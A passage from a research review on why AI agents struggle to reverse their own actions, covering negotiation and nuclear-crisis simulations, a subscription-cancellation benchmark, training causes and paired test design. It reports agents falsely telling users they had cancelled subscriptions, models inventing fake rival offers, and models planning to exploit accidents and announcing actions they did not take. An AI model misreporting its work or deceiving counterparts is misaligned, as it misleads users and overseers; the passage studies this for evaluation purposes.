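| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 0% |
| Simple program | 92.2% | 27.3% | 0% |

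Of the 7,800 negotiations where any deal would have been bad, only one ended in a deal, which Qwen3.6-Plus made. The models were much less successful at getting good terms. The best one won only about 77% of what an ideal strategy for the simulation would have won. The models also did worse when the other side's messages gave honest hints about its attitude, partly because a friendly tone led them to concede too much.

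If agents had a general difficulty with walking away, one would expect the opposite pattern, with good terms but too many bad deals. However, an agent can also avoid a bad deal without walking away, by haggling until the rounds run out or the other side gives up. The simple program never made a bad deal either, because it never goes beyond its limit, but it has no way of deciding when to leave. GPT-4o-mini made no bad deals but failed to agree in almost half of the negotiations where a good deal was available.

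Zhang and colleagues also found that the models differed in how often they recognised that no deal was possible and ended the negotiation themselves. Some agents kept to their limits less reliably than the table suggests. GLM-5.1, for example, went beyond its own limit in some of the negotiations where no deal was possible, though none of them ended in a deal.

Both experiments made the decision easier than it often is in practice. The fallback was worth nothing, so an agent could follow the rule "never take a loss". Neither experiment included an offer like the $260 contract in the example, which is profitable but worse than the fallback. People who delegate a purchase may also leave the agent to work out what the fallback is worth.

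An agent may also talk about leaving without intending to leave. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some older, smaller models, most often o4-mini, invented alternative offers to strengthen their position. A model that uses this tactic may still accept a bad offer.

### Stepping back in a simulated nuclear crisis

An agent loses little by refusing a deal in a price negotiation, but one that steps back in a military crisis may lose ground to a rival that doesn't. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied longer crises, in which each side could learn from the other's behaviour.

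Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, the model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual action, which could differ from the one it announced. Both sides chose at the same time.

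The models chose from 30 options described in words. Each option also had a value that the models couldn't see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. Eight options were concessions, ranging from symbolic gestures of restraint through ceasefire proposals and withdrawals to surrender. Another, "Return to Start Line", had a value of zero and sent all forces back to their positions before the crisis. This option came closest to restoring the original situation, but it didn't erase what the opponent had learned, because each side could see the other's last five turns and the simulation reminded it of major deceptions for longer.

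In 329 turns, none of the three models chose any of the eight concessions. They chose "Return to Start Line" 45 times, in 6.9% of their decisions. They did sometimes reduce the level of violence. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, which included threats and displays as well as attacks, the other side de-escalated 25% of the time. Payne describes this as less aggression rather than accommodation.

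| Model | Concessions chosen | Average value of actions, no deadline | Average value of actions, deadline | Games won, no deadline | Games won, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The wins in the table exclude games that models played against themselves. GPT-5.2 was much more restrained than the other models in games without a deadline, and it lost every one it played against them. With a deadline, it escalated as far as they did and won most of its games.

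The simulation also included accidents that a player might want to undo. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would push the action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, and it could say so publicly. Payne quotes all three models planning to exploit an accident instead. Gemini, for example, reasoned that its opponent now thought it more reckless than it was and that it could use this to secure its gains. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the models reacted this way.

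Refusing to concede may have been good play in this game. On each turn, the side that chose the higher-valued action gained territory in proportion to the difference in value, and a five-point lead won the game. Threats of a strategic nuclear strike counted for much less until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. The rules did not reward keeping the peace. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns, but the side with slightly more territory still won. A model about to lose also had nothing to gain from surrendering, because it would lose either way.

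The instructions also gave players reasons not to concede anything. One scenario included a warning that backing down would make allies defect. Another included a warning that the side that struck first would probably survive, while the side that hesitated faced annihilation.

The scoring doesn't fully explain why no model ever made even a small concession. The smallest had a value of −5, so choosing it would have lost hardly more territory than "Return to Start Line", which the models did choose. But they couldn't see the values, and they had read in the scenarios that rivals and allies would punish weakness. Payne suggests that training may have made capitulation harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. The results fit both explanations.

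Even if the models were biased against conceding, that would be a tendency rather than a lack of skill. Payne didn't test how well they could end a crisis when told to. One game suggests that they can use de-escalation when it suits them. Claude, told that an enemy nuclear attack was imminent, noted that the intelligence was uncertain and opened with "Return to Start Line". Gemini de-escalated in response, and Claude then gradually gained the upper hand and won. A version of the game in which both sides lost points for every escalation would show whether the models concede when doing so improves their score.

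### Money already spent

Economists call money that can't be recovered a sunk cost. A person who has sunk a lot of money into a project may keep going because of that money, even when the project no longer makes sense. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, notes that Staw documented this "escalation of commitment" in organisations in 1976.

Suppose a company has spent $8 million on a warehouse system, and finishing it would cost another $3 million and bring in $2 million. The company should stop, because finishing would lose $1 million, and that would be true even if it had already spent $80 million. But past work often makes finishing cheaper, and if only $1 million of work remained, the company should finish the system. A model's choice to continue therefore doesn't show on its own that past spending influenced it. A fair test gives the model two versions of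 a decision that differ only in how much has already gone into the project.

According to *CogBias*, Malberg and colleagues (2024) found that language models recommended continuing failing projects when the question mentioned sunk costs, even if the expected returns favoured stopping. The models were advising on somebody else's project. An agent might be either more or less inclined to continue a project it had worked on itself, and it would also have to notice that the project was failing.

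*TERMS-Bench* offers some loose evidence in the other direction. An agent that has haggled for nine rounds has also put in effort it can't get back, yet only one of the 7,800 hopeless negotiations ended in a bad deal. Past effort therefore rarely, if ever, led agents to accept a loss. It may still have kept them negotiating too long, which the rate of bad deals doesn't measure.

### Cancelling through an obstructive website

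Companies that lose money when a customer cancels a subscription have a reason to make cancelling difficult. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested how well 17 models with downloadable weights cancel subscriptions on simulated websites. The benchmark has 96 situations involving eight services, each in three versions.

On the plain website, the agent goes from the account page to a confirmation page, and the subscription ends. The obstructive website first shows a page about what the customer will lose. It then offers a discount or a one-month pause, and the button for refusing both reads "No thanks, I'd rather pay full price elsewhere". An optional exit survey comes next, followed by the confirmation page.

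In both of these versions, the user's standing instructions tell the agent to cancel outright and accept no offers, discounts, pauses or downgrades. The third version uses the obstructive website without this rule, but the user still plainly tells the agent to cancel.

The table shows how often the agents cancelled. The fourth column of figures gives the share of cases without the advance rule in which the agent accepted an offer or a pause. The last column gives the share of all cases on the obstructive website in which the agent falsely told the user it had cancelled.

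| Model | Plain website | Obstructive, with rule | Obstructive, no rule | Accepted an offer or pause, no rule | False report of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 100% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 100% | 94% | 97% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 100% | 100% | 84% | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 99% | 82% | 52% | 28% | 13% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 100% | 78% | 42% | 1% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 100% | 100% | 16% | 84% | 3% |
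| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 28% | 0% | 9% | 0% | 68% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 100% | 90% | 0% | 100% | 4% |
| Nine other models | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 17 | 96% | 91% | 76% | 13% | 7% |

Comparing the first two columns of figures shows how much difficulty the website adds. The model, the service, the request and the user's rule are the same in both, so apart from chance, only the extra pages can explain a drop. They account for all of OLMo's 22-point shortfall. Qwen3.5-0.8B failed in 72% of cases even on the plain website, so obstruction doesn't explain most of its failures. On average, the obstructive pages lowered the cancellation rate by about 5 points.

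No agent accepted an offer or a pause when the user had ruled them out, so persuasion doesn't explain that drop. Some agents instead failed to finish the longer route, for example by stopping at the exit survey. The obstructive website differs from the plain one in both wording and number of pages, and Liu didn't test a neutral route of the same length. Such a test would show whether the agents had trouble with the pressure or just with the extra steps.

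Leaving out the advance rule lowered the average from 91% to 76%, a larger drop than adding the obstructive pages caused. Nemotron went from always cancelling to accepting an offer or a pause in 84% of cases, and Gemma-4-E2B accepted one every time. These two models evidently didn't treat an instruction to cancel as a refusal of a discount. Their results with the rule show that they can cancel but tend not to without it, and that a single sentence from the user largely prevents this failure. But accepted offers and pauses account for only about half of the failures without the rule. In the rest, the agent neither cancelled nor accepted anything.

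In 184 (42%) of the 440 attempts on the obstructive website that ended without a cancellation, the agent told the user that it had succeeded, and a user who believes such a report keeps paying. Qwen3.5-0.8B made 108 of these false reports.

Most of the larger models had no difficulty with any version, so for them the test is too easy to reveal a weakness at cancelling. The simulated websites contained only text, and real companies combine and adapt these devices in other ways. Liu also didn't test any of the leading proprietary models.

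The benchmark has no matching sign-up task. The closest are tasks in which the agent books a gym membership or a phone plan. It has to find the right one of six options, share only the necessary personal details and ask for consent where the user wants to be consulted. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, succeeded in 82% of all the booking tasks and 100% of the cancellations. The bookings require much more of the agent, so this gap may not mean that cancelling is easier than signing up.

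A matched pair would have the agent join a service and then leave it through equally simple pages. Real services are often harder to leave than to join, because companies want customers to sign up and stay. An agent could therefore show a large reversal gap on real websites even if it were just as good at cancelling as at signing up.

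## What training data and training methods may contribute

Undoing is sometimes hard for reasons outside the agent, such as services that are harder to leave than to join. Training may add to the difficulty. A language-model agent usually learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, then imitates recorded runs of tasks, and then practises on tasks where it is rewarded for success. Each stage could teach it more about reaching a goal than about undoing its actions.

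### Facts learned in one direction

A model that has learned "A is B" may fail when a question starts from B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure the reversal curse. The workshop version of their paper, *The Reversal Curse*, reports that GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but questions such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" only 33% of the time.

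The likely cause is that these models learn from left to right. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, training on "A is B" directly reinforces the prediction of B from A, whereas the reverse question calls for a prediction of A from B. In simplified form, the model learns the probability of the sentence as a product:

*p*(A, B) = *p*(A) × *p*(B | A)

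Nothing in this product trains the model to compute *p*(A | B). *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early remedy, training on every text in both directions while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

A model might also fail because it doesn't understand that "son" is the inverse of "father". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated this from the effect of word order by training small models from scratch on invented families. After reading "A is the father of B", a model might be asked "Who is the son of A?", which requires the inverse relation but keeps A before B. With suitable training, the models got over 95% of such questions right. Their accuracy was far lower when the question started from B. It fell just as much for relations such as friendship,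 which have no separate inverse to learn, so word order was the main problem.

The same models learned people's jobs from sentences in both orders, such as "A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A", and their forward and reverse accuracy were nearly identical. The comparison with family ties is imperfect because there were only 300 jobs but up to a million names. Zhu and colleagues also trained a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text. It showed hardly any gap even on the family facts, and did about 4% better in reverse on average. They consider their diffusion training too immature to support more than a qualitative conclusion, and they didn't test for the gap in models already trained on ordinary text.

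Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden parts of sentences linking A to B. The models could then recall A from B with up to 100% accuracy. When the training never hid A, so that the models never had to predict it, this accuracy fell to 0% on all three sets of facts in the comparison. Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. If actions work the same way, practice at doing something would not automatically teach a model to undo it.

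### Several starting points with one result

Reversal can also be hard because a result doesn't reveal what came before it, as with the calendar that an agent set to private. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, reproduced this situation with random strings of eight characters. Each string B had *K* different strings A that led to it. Going from A to B, there was one right answer. Going back, there were *K* equally good ones, so even a perfect model could only spread its guesses evenly and would still have an average error, or loss, of ln *K*. Subtracting this unavoidable part leaves the excess loss:

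excess loss = observed loss − ln *K*

With *K* = 5, a GPT-2 network trained from scratch had an excess loss of 0.91 forwards and 2.07 backwards, a gap of 1.16. A simpler network that doesn't work from left to right had a gap of only 0.22. With *K* = 1, the GPT-2 network showed no gap, but its loss was 3.60 in both directions. It had learned neither direction well, so this is weak evidence that the two are equally easy.

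The large gap may not carry over to working agents, because they run on models already trained on ordinary text. When Sahasrabudhe started from a version of GPT-2 trained this way, the gap was only 0.06 with *K* = 5, and with *K* = 8 the model did slightly better going back.

In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) gave small networks a short code that identified the right starting string, so the backward direction was no longer ambiguous. The networks needed 1.7 to 4.4 times as many training steps to learn the forward direction, even though it had never been ambiguous. With *K* = 5, they needed 2,650 steps forwards and 600 backwards. Sahasrabudhe suggests that the backward task had a group structure that the network could reuse, whereas the forward task required it to memorise each pair separately.

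These figures come from single training runs, and part of the difference may be because the backward answers were shorter, at four characters rather than six. But the result suggests that the reverse direction isn't always slower to learn once a record, such as a note of the calendar's old setting, removes the ambiguity.

### Recalling a fact and reversing an action

The reversal curse mainly affects facts that a model has to recall from training, but an agent that has just moved a meeting usually still has a record of the move in its context. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-3 could reverse facts almost perfectly when they were in its prompt, although it scored 0% in reverse on facts it had learned through extra training. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) also found that models can use information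 more flexibly when it is in the prompt, though with exceptions. Zhu and colleagues' small models did worse in reverse even on facts in the prompt, so this advantage may depend on a model's size or the breadth of its training.

Forward tasks also require a kind of reverse recall. Suppose a manual explains that the "archive" command hides a project and the "restore" command brings it back. Whether the user wants to hide the project or bring it back, the agent has to recall the command from its effect. Weakness at this kind of recall would lower success in both directions and wouldn't necessarily produce a reversal gap.

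Planning a way back is also different from listing steps in reverse order. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (Ren, Ichter and Majumdar, 2024) tested the two separately with GPT-4o. The model had to find the shortest route through a network, turn one list of numbers into another, or restack coloured blocks. It either planned normally, wrote its plan starting with the last step, or solved the puzzle with the start and goal swapped and then converted that solution into a plan for the original puzzle. The table shows success rates for four of the ten sets of puzzles, with 200 trials each.

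| Puzzle | Normal plan | Last step first | Start and goal swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with two-way connections, 12 points | 82.5% | 74.5% | 84.5% |
| Network with one-way connections, 12 points | 62.5% | 29.0% | 67.0% |
| Lists of numbers (shift, reverse and swap) | 50.0% | 36.0% | 52.0% |
| Coloured blocks | 39.5% | 20.5% | 34.5% |

Across all ten sets, writing the last step first lowered success by an average of 18 percentage points, but swapping the start and the goal lowered it by less than one point. An agent undoing something faces the swapped version, because it starts from the result and plans toward the earlier state.

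The normal and swapped puzzles are nearly matched pairs for the two-way networks, lists and blocks, but not for the one-way networks. Swapping a one-way network reverses every connection, and GPT-4o had to rewrite the network that way before it could plan. GPT-4o is an old model, and these are tidy puzzles in which every step has a known inverse. Still, GPT-4o was clearly worse at writing plans backwards but almost no worse at planning a return. The reversal curse is therefore a poor explanation for agents' failures to undo things.

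### Demonstrations that end at success

The recorded runs that agents imitate are a more plausible cause. The person or program making a recording typically starts from a prepared state, completes the task and stops. Developers often discard failed runs, and software resets the machine before the next task, so few of the remaining recordings show anyone undoing an action.

Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, describe one such filter exactly. Their system generates practice runs on imitation websites and applies a check, κ, that gives 1 if the requested change is in place and 0 if it isn't. The system keeps a run only if

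κ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) = 0 and κ(*s*<sub>T</sub>) = 1

where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the state at the start and *s*<sub>T</sub> the state at the end. The rule prevents a run from passing when the agent has done nothing. It also excludes every case where the right response is to leave things alone, and every run in which the agent makes the requested change and then takes it back. The request itself can still be to remove something. Pham-Dinh and colleagues also added 629 runs with a deliberate mistake and its correction, about 14% of the total.

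Bu and colleagues tested whether training agents on examples of recovery makes a difference. Their benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, has 1,216 cases in which an agent must take over a computer after a mistake that an agent actually made and finish the task. To create training examples, they had agents attempt 20,000 other tasks many times. When an attempt failed, one model located the mistake and suggested a remedy, and another continued from there.

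They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general model, on a mixture in which a tenth of the steps showed recovery. Training raised its success rate from 3.0% to 36.6% when it took over one step after the mistake, and from 1.3% to 26.7% when it took over five steps after. But the mixture also contained 720,000 ordinary steps, which probably made the model better at using a computer in general.

A smaller experiment separates the two effects by training each version of the model on exactly 100,000 steps.

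| Training steps | Recognised the mistake | Finished after a mistake | Finished ordinary OSWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ordinary steps by people | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| 90,000 ordinary and 10,000 recovery steps by people | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| 90,000 ordinary steps by people, 10,000 recovery steps from agents' mistakes | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| 90,000 ordinary and 10,000 recovery steps, all by agents | 32.1% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

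Training on recoveries by people hardly helped, but training on recoveries from agents' own mistakes nearly doubled the success rate after a mistake, from 10.4% to 19.5%. Ordinary performance improved much less. Bu and colleagues argue that recoveries by people helped little because existing recordings mostly show mistakes that are obvious at once, such as a bad click, while agents often misjudge the plan or their progress and can't tell until several steps later.

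Too many recovery examples can hurt performance. When they made up 30% of the training steps, success on OSWorld fell to 14.8%, lower than with none. The fully trained models also sometimes wasted steps reconsidering unnecessarily.

This is good evidence that the choice of examples affects recovery, because the amount of training stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about undoing, because the benchmark doesn't require it. A lack of examples also leaves much unexplained, since even the best of the four versions failed in nearly four-fifths of the cases.

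### Learning when to stop

Ending an activity often takes extra steps after the main result is in place. An agent that has learned to stop as soon as it sees that result would leave those steps undone. Pham-Dinh and colleagues found that training can greatly change when an agent stops. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, mostly on runs with a single interaction, such as setting a filter. Its success at single interactions on unfamiliar websites rose from 55.3% to 80.3%, but it started ending whole tasks early.

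| Whole tasks | Median number of steps, before and after training | Success, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar imitation websites | 18 → 9 | 38.7% → 39.2% |
| WebArena-Lite | 40 → 8 | 27.1% → 20.3% |
| WebVoyager | 80 → 9 | 45.5% → 32.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 100 → 14 | 17.9% → 8.6% |

The researchers then trained another version on the same runs without the final step, in which the agent declares that it is done. This agent used all 40 permitted actions in 96% of its attempts, both on the imitation websites and on WebArena-Lite. Its success rates were 34.4% and 22.5% respectively, not clearly different from those of the agent that stopped early. So the final step in the training runs largely determined when the agent stopped, but removing it didn't teach the agent to use the extra actions effectively.

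Adding a planner, which was an untrained copy of the model, helped more. It divided each task into steps, gave them to the trained copy one at a time and determined when the whole task was finished. Success rose to 58.1% on the imitation websites and 36.4% on WebArena-Lite. When an untrained model carried out the steps instead, success reached only 45.2% and 30.7%, so the training on single interactions was useful once the planner determined when to stop.

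The experiment didn't score agents on cleanup, but it makes one cause of unfinished cleanup plausible. An agent trained on recordings that end at the first visible success would learn to stop there too. The version that ran to the limit suggests that running longer won't help unless the agent can also identify what remains to be done.

### Rewards for completion

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), language-model agents typically receive a reward of 1 if a verifier finds the task solved at the end of an attempt and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent arranging the project review reserves three rooms, chooses one and forgets the other two. If the verifier checks only that the meeting is scheduled, the agent receives the same reward as one that releases the spare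 rooms.

Clearing up can even reduce the agent's reward. Many training methods multiply a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step that passes before the agent receives it. A reward worth γ<sup>*T*</sup> after *T* steps is worth γ<sup>*T*+2</sup> if the agent first spends two steps releasing the rooms. A limit on the number of steps has a similar effect, because each step spent clearing up leaves one fewer for the task.

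The guide also recommends training environments that can save and restore their entire state. This is practical for long tasks, but if software restores the environment after every attempt, the agent never has to deal with what it left behind.

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained an agent to reset its own environment. In simulated control tasks, one policy earned a reward for doing the task and another for returning to states like those at the start. The two policies took turns, and a manual reset followed only if the agent repeatedly failed to return.

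The reset policy could also block actions. For each action *a* that the forward policy proposed in state *s*, it estimated how well it could return afterwards. If this estimate, *Q*<sub>reset</sub>(*s*, *a*), was below a threshold, the reset policy took over before the agent took the action. When the reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the probability of getting back, much like the φ<sub>π</sub> that Grinsztajn and colleagues use to define reversibility.

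One task was to catch a ball in a cup. An agent with only the task reward, and no resets, kept the ball in the cup once it had caught it, because that earned the most reward. It got no more practice and never learned to catch the ball from below. The agent with a reset policy took the ball out after each attempt, which let it practice catching again, and it learned the task.

In a task where the agent pushed a puck, the method learned somewhat more slowly than ordinary training but eventually earned the same reward with half as many manual resets. In a task where a simulated cheetah could fall off a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many resets and ended with a substantially higher reward. In a simple grid, two goals gave the same task reward, but the agent could leave only one of them. Only the reset policy gave the agent a reason to avoid the other.

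These experiments show that a reward for returning can change how an agent acts, even while it is still pursuing its goal. They measured task reward and manual resets, so they don't give a reversal gap. The agents were also small control networks, and their starting state was easy to recognise. A language-model agent working in an office would need a checker that could tell a reservation the agent forgot to cancel from one a colleague made in the meantime.

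Rewards for restoration can also go wrong, as when Yildirim and colleagues' robot learned to stay still instead of bringing the cube back. No published experiment appears to have added a reward for restoration, or a penalty for leaving things behind, to the training of language-model agents while keeping the rest of the training the same.

### Causes tested by changing the training

Researchers have tested four of these possible causes by changing the order of facts in a model's training data, the examples of recovery, the final "done" step or, in simulated control, the reward for returning. Each change affected behaviour, so the evidence for these causes is more than correlation. But the researchers measured recall, task completion after a mistake, the length of a run and the number of manual resets. They didn't compare success at undoing a task with success at doing it. Mahajan and colleagues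 did compare both directions in an image model, and adding reversed pairs of images to the training didn't narrow the difference.

Other explanations rest on comparisons between models that differ in many ways. For example, Bang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on one-directional runs weakened specialised agents, but nobody varied only that training in a single model. The preference for adding over removing is a similarly weak explanation, because the studies that found it in language models didn't vary the training to see where it came from. The case against rewarding language-model agents only for completion rests so far on reasoning about incentives, and the only supporting evidence comes from simulated control.

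## Designing tests that pair each task with its reversal

Research on agents in general, like research on training, rarely compares doing with undoing. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works relevant to agents that keep information from one task to the next, such as memories, permissions and open commitments. It concludes that researchers study rollback as a mechanism but "almost never as a measured capability". Only 27 works (6%) offer any form of rollback, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. None of the 27 reports how often recovery succeeds after something goes wrong, or what resources it takes.

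The count of 27 is approximate. A second person labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first person's labels, and the two agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as involving rollback. The count also combines reverting an agent's own records, compensating for a half-finished workflow and undoing an effect in the outside world. The search covered January 2023 to June 2026, plus some older foundational works, and Ding and colleagues don't claim it is complete. *UndoBench* and other later studies do measure recovery.

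The broad conclusion still holds, because even three times as many works on rollback would be far fewer than 269. Revealing a reversal gap requires testing the same agent in both directions, not just measuring recovery.

### Building a matched pair

Call the state before the forward task A and the state after it B.

Researchers first have to declare which parts of the state count, as Waghmare and Sufi did for their recovery experiments. In Git, they compared the latest commit on the branch, the changes staged for the next commit, the working files and any markers of an unfinished merge. They ignored timestamps and Git's private log of earlier positions. In the database, they compared tables and rows but not the layout of the file on disk.

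The reverse task should start from a copy of B that a script or a skilled person has built and that passes the forward checker. If it starts from the agent's own output, mistakes in the forward task also affect the reverse score, as may have happened with the image models in *Do-Undo*.

For *SWE-Residual*, Li and colleagues rebuilt each starting state in a fresh environment, including any running programs, and then reran the original checker to confirm that it still failed. This method would also suit a paired test, which would keep only the states that pass the checker.

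An agent that starts from a prepared state has no record of how that state came about. It should therefore receive a short log of the changes, including the old values. Without the log, the agent has to guess how to make some reversals, as with the calendar set to private. A separate run in which the agent undoes its own successful work would show whether remembering that work helps.

Both directions need the same tools, permissions and step budget. The budget has to be large enough for the longer direction. If the forward task takes eight steps and the reverse takes fifteen, a limit of ten makes only the reverse impossible to finish. Guardrails have to be the same too, and researchers should repeat the tests without them, because a guardrail that blocks cancellations can by itself create a gap between the two directions. *UndoBench* uses the same random seed in both directions, but some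 chance differences remain because, as Sah and colleagues note, commercial providers don't guarantee identical output from identical seeds.

### Unasked, asked and shown the target

Each reversal should run under three conditions, including a plain request without a picture, which Bang and colleagues didn't test.

| Condition | What the agent receives | Possible reasons for failure |
|---|---|---|
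| Unasked | A task that an earlier mistake interferes with, and permission to correct mistakes | It didn't notice the mistake, didn't try to undo it or couldn't |
| Asked | A plain request to undo the change | It couldn't work out the earlier state or couldn't get back to it |
| Asked, target shown | The same request with a description or picture of A | It couldn't get back to A |

The explicit permission matters in the unasked condition because an agent that removes a colleague's work on its own initiative may be overstepping.

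The reversal gap should include only the two conditions in which the agent is asked to act, because the forward task always comes with an instruction. If the agent sees a picture of the target in one direction, it should also see one in the other direction.

### Scoring restoration, harm and leftovers

A colleague may do legitimate work between the change and its reversal. If we treat each state as a set of facts, as planning theory does, we can call the facts the colleague added *L* and the final state *F*.

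| Score | The agent passes if | A failure in the calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration | A \ B ⊆ *F* | The one-to-one isn't back on Thursday |
| No harm to other work | (A ∩ B) ∪ *L* ⊆ *F* | A colleague's new booking has disappeared |
| No leftovers | *F* ⊆ A ∪ *L* | The room is still reserved for the review |

An agent that passes all three checks ends with exactly A ∪ *L*, the earlier state plus the colleague's later work. A single score would hide which checks an agent failed. For example, an agent that puts back a saved copy can pass on restoration and leftovers while erasing everything in *L*.

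These definitions don't work if the colleague has changed the thing the agent has to restore, for instance by moving the one-to-one to the following week. For such cases, researchers have to decide beforehand which result to accept, or leave the case out.

Leftovers are easy to miss. When Waghmare and Sufi created and then deleted a database table that numbered its rows automatically, the database kept an empty internal table it had made for the numbering. Whether this counts as a leftover depends on the declared boundary.

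Several existing benchmarks contain parts of a suitable checker. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a checker for 507 business cases, some of which involve cancelling or reinstating insurance. It compares the final records with the correct ones, regardless of the steps the agent took, and detects duplicates and changes to unrelated records. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes between completing a task, making only the changes the user authorised, and causing side effects that outsiders can see. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends searching the record of the agent's actions separately for side effects, because nobody can list every possible one in advance.

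That record also shows harm that the agent caused and then repaired. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) counts harm even if the agent later restores the state. This rule is sensible for judging safety, but as the only score it would treat an agent that repairs its damage the same as one that doesn't.

Some systems' behaviour varies even when nobody changes them, so a test of whether an undo restored the original behaviour needs a baseline. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) studies agents whose instructions an optimiser rewrites, and it measures chance variation by running an unchanged agent twice. Putting back the saved instructions scored 0.95 for recovering the original behaviour, the same as the unchanged agent's second run. The score was about 0.16 lower when the optimiser had to write an undo without seeing the old instructions.

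The checker needs testing before any agent runs. Sah and colleagues tested theirs on 72 adversarial cases, and it passed them all. A checker for reversals should at least accept A, reject B and reject a copy of A with one item left over.

### Easy reversals and cases to leave alone

A good test includes some pairs whose reverse is known to be easier, such as inserting a peg and pulling it out or, in software, setting up a search filter with ten conditions and clearing it with one button. If an agent does better at these reversals, the test can evidently detect a difference in either direction. If it does worse, researchers should check the instructions and the checker before concluding that the agent has trouble with undoing.

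The test also needs cases where the right answer is to change nothing. For example, the user might ask the agent to restore a setting that somebody has already restored.

When the correct response is to change nothing, an agent that has crashed also passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a benchmark that counts an agent as successful when it returns nothing. Each case of this kind therefore needs a similar case that requires a change, and the agent should get credit only for handling both correctly, as in *AGENTABSTAIN*. The results belong in a separate score because they measure judgement about when to act rather than skill at reversal.

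### A worked example with 100 pairs

Suppose an agent attempts 100 matched pairs once in each direction, with these invented results.

| | Reverse succeeds | Reverse fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward succeeds | 55 | 35 | 90 |
| Forward fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The agent completed 90% of the forward tasks and 60% of the reverse tasks, so its reversal gap is 30 percentage points. Of the 90 pairs where it completed the forward task, it also completed the reverse in 55, or 61%. This figure works like the conditional recovery rate in *UndoBench*.

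The 61% success rate on reversals after a forward success can't replace the gap between the forward and reversal success rates. If an agent succeeded at 60% of tasks in both directions and the results were independent, it would also complete about 60% of reversals after a forward success, but its gap would be zero.

McNemar's test checks whether the gap could easily be due to chance. It ignores the 60 pairs in which both directions succeeded or both failed, because they don't favour either direction. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the forward task succeeded and *c* the number in which only the reverse succeeded. If the two directions were equally hard, *b* and *c* should be about the same. The statistic is

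(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (35 − 5)² / (35 + 5) = 22.5

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. *The Regression Tax* (2026), which compares agents with and without extra written guidance, uses an exact version of this test. In the example, if both directions were equally hard, the exact version puts the probability of a result at least this lopsided at about 1.4 in a million.

A confidence interval is more informative, because it shows how large the gap might be. With *n* pairs, the standard error of the gap is approximately

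√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(40 − 9) / 100 ≈ 0.056

which gives a 95% interval from about 19 to 41 points.

Pairing often makes a comparison much more precise. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming in a game engine, researchers can typically detect a difference of 9.2 points between two models with 84 tasks if they compare the models task by task. If they ignore the pairing, the difference must be 18.3 points. In the worked example, pairing adds little precision because success on a task hardly predicts success on its reversal, but it still ensures that both scores come from the same objects and states.

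### Subtracting the difficulty of the tasks

The 30-point gap might arise because the reverse tasks are harder for everyone. To find out, researchers can give the same pairs to a reference solver, such as a group of skilled people or a script. Suppose it succeeds at 95% of the forward tasks and 85% of the reverse tasks. Its gap is 10 points, so task difficulty doesn't explain the other 20 points of the agent's gap.

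The 20-point remainder is less certain than the original 30-point gap because the reference solver's gap is also an estimate. If the solver completed only the forward task in 12 pairs and only the reverse in 2, the 95% interval for the remainder would run from roughly 7 to 33 points, assuming the two gaps are independent.

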